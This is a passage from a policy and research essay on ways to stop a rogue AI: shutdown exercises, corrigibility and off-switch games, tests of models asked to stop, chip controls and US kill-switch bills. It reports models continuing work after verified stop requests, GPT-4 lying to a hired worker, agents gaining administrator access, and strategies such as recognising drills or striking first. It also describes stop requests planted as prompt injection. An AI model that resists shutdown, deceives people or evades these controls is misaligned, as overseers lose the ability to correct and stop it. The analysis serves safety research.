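These conclusions justify only limited pessimism, because the paper did not assess every option. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing up networks, and efforts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also set aside microwave weapons and military strikes on power or computing facilities, because a brief look suggested they would be hard to use on a global scale. Many simultaneous local shutdowns, agreed in advance by several governments, might work better than anything he assessed.

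### An exercise for American officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises based on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour exercise, participants played senior American officials advising the president. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

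Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In all four exercises, they wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, what to unplug first or how much their emergency measures would harm the economy. They asked for ways to shut down selected systems, and for backups that could keep finance, food supply and health care going.

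Backups can increase people's leverage over a rogue AI, even though they don't affect it directly. A country that can feed its people and give them medical care without its usual networks can turn those networks off without causing intolerable harm. Without backups, the same shutdown might be technically possible but too harmful to order.

The participants' choices also depended heavily on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible, so a rogue AI might gain time by making its attack look like a foreign government's.

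Once they knew the attacker was an AI, participants looked for ways to fight back, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the exercises, they could not agree on what civilians should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercises are good evidence of what informed people would ask for, but nobody tested whether any of it would work. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but that was partly because in the scenario the agents spread worldwide before anyone identified them. Vermeer is also one of the four authors, so the exercises don't independently confirm his paper.

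### Dependence on human labour

People could also stop working for a rogue AI. Today's systems depend on people to replace failed parts, make chips, run power stations and pay the bills. Withholding this labour would cause much less collateral damage than Vermeer's options, because people could go on working for one another.

It would usually be slow, though. If 2 per cent of a system's remaining computers failed each month and nobody repaired them, the share still working would be:

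share working after n months = 0.98ⁿ

About half would still work after 34 months. A broken cooling system or an empty fuel tank could stop a whole site much sooner, but an AI system with many sites could move its work to another.

A boycott would also need almost everyone to take part. If 1,000 technicians could do a job that required ten, and 98 per cent of them refused, the system would still have 20 to choose from. Some might not know that an AI was hiring them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a safety test in which GPT-4 had to hire someone through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind.

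Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI can keep running without human maintainers, but he doesn't say when this might become possible. The assumption is reasonable for a worst case, and it rules out waiting for the hardware to fail. If a real system still needed maintenance, people might do better to contain it and let its machines wear out than to attack infrastructure they share with it.

A system would probably stop depending on people for these needs at different times. It might be able to get its own money early, since an agent can earn or steal it online. Maintenance and power supply would require robots that can do varied physical work in many places. Chip making would also require control of a long chain of specialised factories and suppliers, so it may be the last job that people could withhold. But a system that already had enough chips could run for years without new ones, so withholding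 them would give people little leverage in an emergency.

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that human labour could stay valuable to AI systems for much longer than many people expect. People might remain better at some tasks. Even if they didn't, they could have a *comparative advantage*, meaning they would give up less than an AI would by doing a particular job.

For example, an AI might be able to write 100 programs or repair ten machines in an hour, while a person can write one program or repair two machines. In the time each needs for one repair, the AI could write ten programs and the person half a program. If the AI gives the person five programs for each repair, both gain.

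In this example the AI has a reason to trade, but that gives people little power over it. If they refused to work, it could repair the machines itself and would be only five programs worse off per repair. Comparative advantage also doesn't stop an AI from forcing people to work, or from building robots cheap enough to replace them. Salib and Goldstein accept that some future systems may need nothing from people. They expect less powerful systems to dominate in the short and medium term, and those are the ones they think law can influence.

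### Threats and pre-emptive attacks

An AI system may stop an attack if it expects people to cut its power otherwise. Its decision would depend on how much it would lose from the cut and how likely it thought people were to make it. If the system would lose 50 units of whatever it values, and it saw a 10 per cent chance of a cut, it would give up at most five units to avoid that risk. When the cut would also do people enormous harm, the system has good reason to think they are bluffing.

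Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, analyses such conflicts with a model that political scientists use to explain wars. Two sides want shares of the same resources. They can agree on a split or fight for everything, but fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a fight would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect to get:

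0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total

If each side expects to get 0.4 of the total by fighting, both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. If a fight would destroy 60 per cent of the total, each side could expect only 0.2, so more splits would be acceptable to both. Sharing infrastructure can make peace more likely because both sides have more to lose from fighting.

An agreement may be impossible if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between people and AI systems, because they have fought no earlier wars to learn from, AI abilities are hard to measure, and people may assume that AI systems will always be docile.

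A secret weakness would add to this problem. People who knew about it would rate their chances higher than the AI would, and they could correct the AI's estimate only by revealing the weakness or at least proving that it existed. The AI could then try to repair it. Threats therefore work best when they rely on weaknesses that a system can't fix even when it knows about them.

An agreement can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI system have to divide resources worth 1 this year and another 1 next year. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight this year, but only 10 per cent next year. Whoever wins this year gets the resources for both years, minus the 20 per cent that fighting destroys.

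value to people of fighting now = 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44

If they make peace, the AI could let them have everything this year. But next year it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a fight, so it would leave them no more than 0.28.

most that people could get from peace = 1 + 0.28 = 1.28

People would therefore do better to attack now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 1.5 and the AI 0.5 over the two years, since the AI could expect only 0.16 from a fight this year. But people would have to trust the AI to hand over half of next year's resources when it was strong enough to keep most of them.

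The AI can do the same calculation, so it has a reason to strike first. It could also hide how fast it was improving, or make itself less dependent on people before they acted. If people publicly threatened to cut its power, it would know exactly which dependence to end, and it might store fuel, move copies of itself elsewhere or gain control of the switches.

Goldstein also expects compromise over off switches to be unusually hard, because an AI system that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute. His model assumes that the AI acts rationally, has goals that conflict with people's and is about as powerful as they are. The model is less useful for today's agents, which seem far less able to plan for this kind of conflict, or for a system so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a fight.

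### Trade as a restraint

Threatening an AI system achieves little if it expects people to shut it down whatever it does. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates this situation for misaligned systems. An AI system is its developer's property, and if only 40 per cent of its goals overlap with the developer's, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to respond with more force. The result is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

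Giving AI systems a legal right not to be shut down probably wouldn't solve the problem, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as the systems became more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over certain harms. For instance, people might give a system computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Courts could enforce ordinary deals like this, but not a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Both sides would value peace more than victory because they could expect to make many more ordinary deals.

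Whether an AI system would keep trading with people or seize their property depends on how long it expects trade to remain useful. Suppose trade is worth 1 unit to it this year, and it values each later year's trade 5 per cent less than the year before. If trade continued forever, it would be worth 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 units, so the system would not end it to seize property worth 12. If the system expected to need nothing from people after three years, trade would be worth less than 3 units, and seizing the property would look better. Property rights might make the system independent of people sooner, because they would let it buy its own generators, chips and robots.

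Some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that human rights often conflict with one another, and that the legal principles for resolving those conflicts could also apply to conflicts between people and AI systems.

### Threats of sabotage between states

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A project to train a powerful AI needs electricity, chips and networks, so it has many of the same physical weaknesses as a rogue system. But here the leverage is over the governments and companies in charge of the project, so the AI system doesn't have to understand the threat or care about it.

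The main criticism is that a state might not be able to carry out such a threat in time, or without starting a war. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent a shift in power. The reactor was a single target in a known place, but a developer could divide AI training among several sites, or save copies of a partly trained model and resume training after an attack.

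States would also have trouble deciding which projects to attack. If 10 out of 200 projects were dangerous, and intelligence services flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they would flag nine dangerous projects and nine or ten harmless ones. About half the attacks would hit harmless projects, and each could provoke retaliation. A government that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its projects or attack its rivals first.

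*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. Greater resilience would make a rival's sabotage less damaging, but it could also make a rogue system inside that industry harder to shut down.

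## Built-in controls compared with weaknesses people find

*Designed controls* are mechanisms that an AI system's makers build in and maintain so that people can stop it. One example is a command that ends an agent's run, and another would be a chip that works only with a current licence. Shutting down a regional power grid to stop an AI system, by contrast, does enormous harm, partly because nobody built the grid for that purpose.

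Designed controls differ from found weaknesses mainly in how developers respond to them. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak will usually try to block it, but if its shutdown command fails, it will try to get the command working again. Repairs therefore tend to remove found weaknesses and preserve designed controls, provided that somebody has the job of making repairs. A company can make an engineer responsible for the shutdown command and check her work, but it has no reason to pay anyone to keep a jailbreak working.

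People can also test a control openly, as often as they like. Suppose a company runs 100 shutdown drills and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, 100 successes in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the rate is probably lower. About 300 successful drills would give the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

However, drills show how well a control would work in an emergency only if the system behaves then as it does in a drill. A system that recognised drills and resisted only in real emergencies could pass all 300.

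### Corrigibility

A control is more dependable if the system doesn't work against it. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or seeking them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this disposition through a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button.

It is easy to write a program that stops when someone presses a button. It is harder to build a reliable stop button for an agent that can consider disabling it, talking people out of pressing it, or building other agents without one. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by running than by stopping, so it has a reason to do these things even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

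Soares and colleagues propose five criteria for the goals of such an agent:

1. They give it a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. They give it no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. They give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. They give it a reason to build new agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, they have it pursue its normal task.

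The third criterion is there because an agent that wanted to be shut down might do something harmful to make people press the button. The fifth rules out an agent that is easy to stop only because it does nothing.

The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down when asked, but the size of the reward has to be right. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its normal work if nobody presses the button, and *c* points for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50 per cent. By giving up one point of its normal work, the agent can mislead its programmers and lower that chance to 10 per cent:

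leaving the button alone = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

preventing a press = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Misleading the programmers pays if c is below 7.75. Now suppose the agent can also give up a point to alarm its programmers and raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent:

provoking a press = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent gains from this if c is above 10.25. It leaves the button alone only if the reward lies between the two figures. The less the agent loses by manipulating, the closer c has to be to 10. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward that is too low or too high causes this kind of problem in general. In their simple model, making shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on removes both incentives.

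An agent like this is indifferent to the button, which is safer than being hostile to it. But it has no reason to repair a broken button, and its designers would have to keep the two values equal as the agent discovered new ways to earn points. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five criteria.

They also reject adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

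*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) deliberately gives up the third criterion by proposing agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would warn people about what it could do. The paper accepts that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down but argues that this problem is not so serious. This argument seems more convincing for an agent that can reach its own off switch than for one that has to frighten somebody into using it.

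A corrigible agent may also be easier to build than this work suggests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not whether it has interfered with the button.

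Thorstad thinks one natural reply is to deny this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. All else being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but his request changes its preference. An agent with similar preferences could want to finish its work and still stop when asked. The example shows that such preferences are possible, but not that training will reliably produce them in a system much more capable than a dog.

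### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept shutdown because it isn't sure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a particular person without knowing exactly what that is. When the robot has an action in mind, it can act at once without consulting her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

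Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being off is worth nothing. The robot doesn't know whether the action is good, but she does:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting for a perfect judge = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the human's decision is worth more because she allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones. The robot's own goal of serving her therefore gives it a reason to keep its off switch working. It has no reason to switch itself off, since that would be worth 0.

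People make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a person who sometimes makes the wrong choice. If she errs with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

waiting for an imperfect judge = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. A robot that estimates she is wrong more often than that will act without asking, for her own good. This can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

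The human error rate that the robot tolerates falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability p, where p is more than one half, and the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers to a person only if that person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p. It therefore defers only to people it considers more reliable than itself. A robot that is 95 per cent sure will ignore anyone who errs more than one time in 20, and at 99 per cent the limit is one time in 100. This is a problem for Durability, because a system that keeps learning has less and less reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several kinds of imperfect human judgement, that the robot keeps its off switch only if it is still uncertain.

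A robot that knows things a person doesn't may not let her switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. Each of the four combinations is equally likely.

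| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. She and the assistant do better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. That policy is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 on average, so the assistant has a reason to bypass her even though it shares her goals completely.

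Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a limited amount of information. Deferring is always an optimal policy for the assistant if the person knows everything the assistant knows, but that is unlikely when the assistant is highly capable and has access to far more data.

All these results assume that the robot aims to do what is best for the person. That assumption matters most for a rogue AI, which may have other goals. Soares and colleagues also argue that uncertainty can fail to protect people even when their wishes play a part in the robot's goal. Suppose programmers tell a robot to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and run experiments to find out. But it would be certain of the goal itself, so it would still resist people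 who tried to stop it from drugging them by switching it off.

In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the off switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other ways to find out might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game by giving the agent a small set of separate goals. Its proof for a single decision leaves out the requirement that any new agents also be corrigible, which the paper addresses for longer games. Even a complete proof would apply only to agents that had those goals, and developers can't yet write goals directly into a language model.

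Corrigible designs may also be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than they needed to be accepted oversight more readily but produced less value, especially when they had many actions to choose from. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" of this kind, which the evidence so far may not justify. Developers competing for customers would have the same doubts for commercial reasons.

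### Asking a model to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some leading models kept working after receiving shutdown requests in tests. Thorstad had warned a few months earlier against concluding too much from such tests. The study he examined involved no serious harm, and another team eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them more clearly how to comply.

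*ShutdownMod* partly supports him. Biyani and colleagues gave the models a named operator, a way to check the digital signature on a request and a reminder that they could check it. These additions usually made the models more likely to stop. On one set of programming tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23 per cent of cases without the additions and in none with them. The failure rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B fell from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent. Since the researchers added several things at once, the signature may account for only part of the difference.

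Even clear instructions did not remove the problem. Some agents confirmed that the signature on the stop request was genuine and continued the task anyway, sometimes explaining that their work was unfinished. Others issued their next command without mentioning the request. A company that watches only for explicit refusals would miss these agents, so it has to check whether they have stopped.

Biyani and colleagues can insert a stop request at any point in a record of an agent's work, including records of real developers' conversations. AI judges found tests built from those conversations much harder to recognise as tests. This helps with the main limitation of shutdown drills, which is that a system may recognise them as tests, although a capable system might learn to recognise the new ones too.

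### Software that does not ask

Operators can restrict or stop an agent without its cooperation. The software that runs a model can stop sending it requests, revoke its credentials, reduce its computing power or end its process. These controls work even if the agent objects to being shut down, as long as it can't access that software. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its agents this way once it realised they were responsible.

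Software shutdown works only on computers the operator controls, and only after a person or program detects that it is needed. In July, OpenAI took nine days to detect that a shutdown was needed.

An agent may also be able to interfere with the shutdown software. Several of OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to a system that supplied their test environment. A shutdown program that depended on a system like that would be much less reliable than one running on separate machines under separate accounts. Somebody could defeat the control by connecting the two systems for convenience, which is another reason to have someone responsible for it.

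Shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that kill switches and rollbacks may be ineffective for agents that take irreversible actions, and that agents working together at superhuman speed are hard to oversee. For example, stopping an agent two minutes after it publishes stolen medical records is too late. Requiring approval before irreversible actions would help more, but would also remove some of the independence that makes the agent worth using.

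### Controls in chips

Controls built into chips could in principle work on a copy of a model that its developer had lost track of, because the copy needs a chip to run on. One example is Gruetzemacher's proposal for hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation. So far, people can judge these controls mostly by their design, and the designs differ greatly in what a chip does when it loses contact with whoever supervises it.

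A *location check* estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds. A trusted server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal takes 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the reply must come from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone who has smuggled the chip abroad can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The check fails if the smuggler extracts the key and puts it in a device near the server. It also doesn't restrict what an AI agent does on a chip that is in its permitted location.

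An *operating licence* is a signed permission that expires. If a chip needs a new licence every week, an agent running on it will stop within a week of being refused one, even if the agent blocks all outside messages. But the issuer has to know which chips to refuse, or else refuse them all. If a technical fault kept the issuer from renewing licences for more than a week, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those in hospitals.

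*Remote disabling* uses a signed command to turn off a chip. This could work in seconds, but the chip has to receive the command, so an agent that controlled the network connection could block it. A chip that needs a licence, by contrast, stops working when it loses contact.

These controls work only on chips that have them. Suppose owners replace a quarter of their chips each year, and every new chip has a control. After three years, about 42 per cent of the chips in use would still lack one (0.75³). An agent that needed thousands of chips might have trouble finding enough without controls, but a single copy of a model may need only a few.

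### Kill-switch legislation in the United States

When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, American AI companies were not required to keep a way of shutting down their models, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would impose this requirement. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

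The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, but only if the company runs the system, offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these companies would have to be able to stop a model from taking new requests, restrict users' access, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely. The company would carry out any order itself, and the government would have no direct access to its servers.

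The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This low threshold makes sense for a shutdown law, since an order would be of little use once people could no longer regain control. Officials could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. They could also act if unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

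The penalties would change a company's incentives once it received an order. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fine for violating an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. The company in the earlier example would lose $10 million by shutting down, so ignoring an order for one day could cost it twice as much as obeying. Before any order, its reasons for waiting would be largely unchanged.

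The bill would have made little difference to the July attack. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and officials could not have ordered it to stop them before anyone knew whose agents they were. The bill also might not cover the scenario of the escaped hacking agent. A mid-sized firm that runs a licensed model would probably fall below the revenue threshold, and it is unclear whether the developer's duty would extend to a copy on hardware the developer can't control.

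Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that Congress should first understand the technology better, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

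Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler are sponsoring a third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. They want national standards for identifying and monitoring dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, as well as shutting them down, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Their bill comes closer to addressing what went wrong in July, when nobody knew whose agents the intruders were.

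Senators were also negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. All the federal kill-switch requirements described here were still proposals at that point.

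Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a legal requirement might lead companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop there, instead of competing on safety. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with cyber intrusions. The speed of the July attack supports that view. His first claim is harder to assess, because without a law a company could have no shutdown capability at all.

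### A switch as a target

Anyone who can fake a shutdown command can use it to sabotage a system. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding a stop request in files and database results that agents read while they worked. The request was written as if it came from a human overseer, and the agents had no way to check whether it did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did.

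These results were nearly the reverse of those for genuine requests. Without a signature check, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models most likely to obey a real request on the same tasks, and Qwen was the least likely. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both tests, so the trade-off isn't absolute. But a developer that trains a model to stop whenever it reads an urgent request to stop has created a new prompt injection for criminals to use. A rogue AI could use it too, for example against AI systems monitoring it.

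The usual defense is to require a digital signature on shutdown commands. It is safer for software outside the model to check the signature and end the run, because models don't always check a signature when they can, or obey the command when they do. The attacker's best option is then to steal the signing key or bribe someone who has it.

Dividing the key to a built-in control among several people makes it harder to steal. Suppose five people each hold a part, and any three of them can send the command. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each person, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least three is about 0.9 per cent. If each person is also reachable 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available about 99 per cent of the time. A single keyholder would have a 10 per cent chance of being corrupted and a 10 per cent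 chance of being unavailable, so dividing the key improves both figures. However, gathering three people takes longer than calling one, and the keyholders' failures would no longer be independent if a rogue AI threatened or deceived all five at once.

### Services that depend on the system

Paul also objected that AI would be used throughout the economy, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. Stopping such software without warning could harm patients even if the alarm was genuine. The more services depend on a single model, the more harm a shutdown would cause and the more reluctant people would be to order one.

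The Kill Switch Act deals with this partly by requiring a proportionate response. Officials might first have a company limit access or disable one ability. If a model were misusing its ability to run code, for instance, the company could remove that ability and let the model keep answering doctors' questions. Disabling one ability would work poorly on a system that was hiding what it could do, because nobody would know which ability to remove.

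Developers might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, according to Anadolu. A backup is useful only if it doesn't share the problem. An earlier version might have learned the same harmful behaviour, and a rogue agent might have planted instructions in data that both versions read. A different company's model, simpler software or a manual procedure would be more independent, though probably less convenient.

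Someone who plans to rely on an undiscovered flaw can't help a hospital prepare in this way, because nobody knows which services the flaw will interrupt, or for how long.

### The options side by side

The table rates each option for people trying to stop a rogue AI. A strong entry in one column can't make up for a failure in another.

| Option | Access | Effect | Durability | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
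| Exploit like the one against KataGo | Good with a copy to practise on, otherwise poor | Weak: the system makes mistakes but keeps running | Mixed: repairs help, but a longer search can still succeed | Small |
| Prompt injection | Only if the agent reads prepared text | Moderate: diverts or delays one run | Weak for fixed text, better for traps that adapt | Probably negative if left unrepaired |
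| Planted weakness | Good if people can deliver the trigger | Potentially strong for a stop trigger | Uncertain, and worst for systems that can retrain themselves | Depends on who else can use it |
| Site power cut | Good with the operator's help, slow without it | Strong at that site, once backup power is off too | Weak against an agent that can move | Good for one site, poor for a region |
| Software shutdown | Good on the operator's own computers, none elsewhere | Strong where it reaches | Good while someone maintains it | Good if dependent services have backups |
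| Chip control | Only on chips that have it | Strong if the chip can't run without a licence | Potentially good, but unproven | Uncertain, as the issuer becomes a target |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The KataGo exploit is rated "mixed" for Durability because attackers also beat a strengthened version of the program, but needed a longer search to do it. One could fairly rate the exploit durable, but a rogue AI might not give people the chance to run such a search.

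Prompt injection gets a negative rating for Net benefit because companies and the public rely on far more agents than they will ever need to stop. The rating would improve after an AI escaped, because people could repair the agents they rely on while the escaped copy kept the flaw.

A sceptic might also object to software shutdown's "good" rating for Durability, arguing that a capable system would eventually learn to disable it. The rating assumes that the system can't reach the shutdown software and that people test the software after each change. If either assumption fails, software shutdown has little advantage over a found weakness. The chip control's rating is even less certain, because a design that is good on paper may fail once skilled people have physical access to the hardware.

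### Where found weaknesses still help

Searching for weaknesses is one of the best ways to improve built-in controls. Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests and found a flaw that developers can now fix by having software verify the sender. Testing classifiers serves the same purpose, since developers learn what a monitor misses when a jailbreak gets past it.

A weakness people have found can also serve as a fallback when a control fails. If a shutdown control fails in 5 per cent of emergencies, and a known weakness would stop the system in a fifth of those, the overall failure rate falls to 4 per cent. The improvement could be smaller, because an agent that can defeat the control is probably better than average at avoiding traps. It could be larger for an agent that has escaped with a fixed copy of its weights, because software shutdown can't reach it but people may still be able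 to exploit its old flaws.
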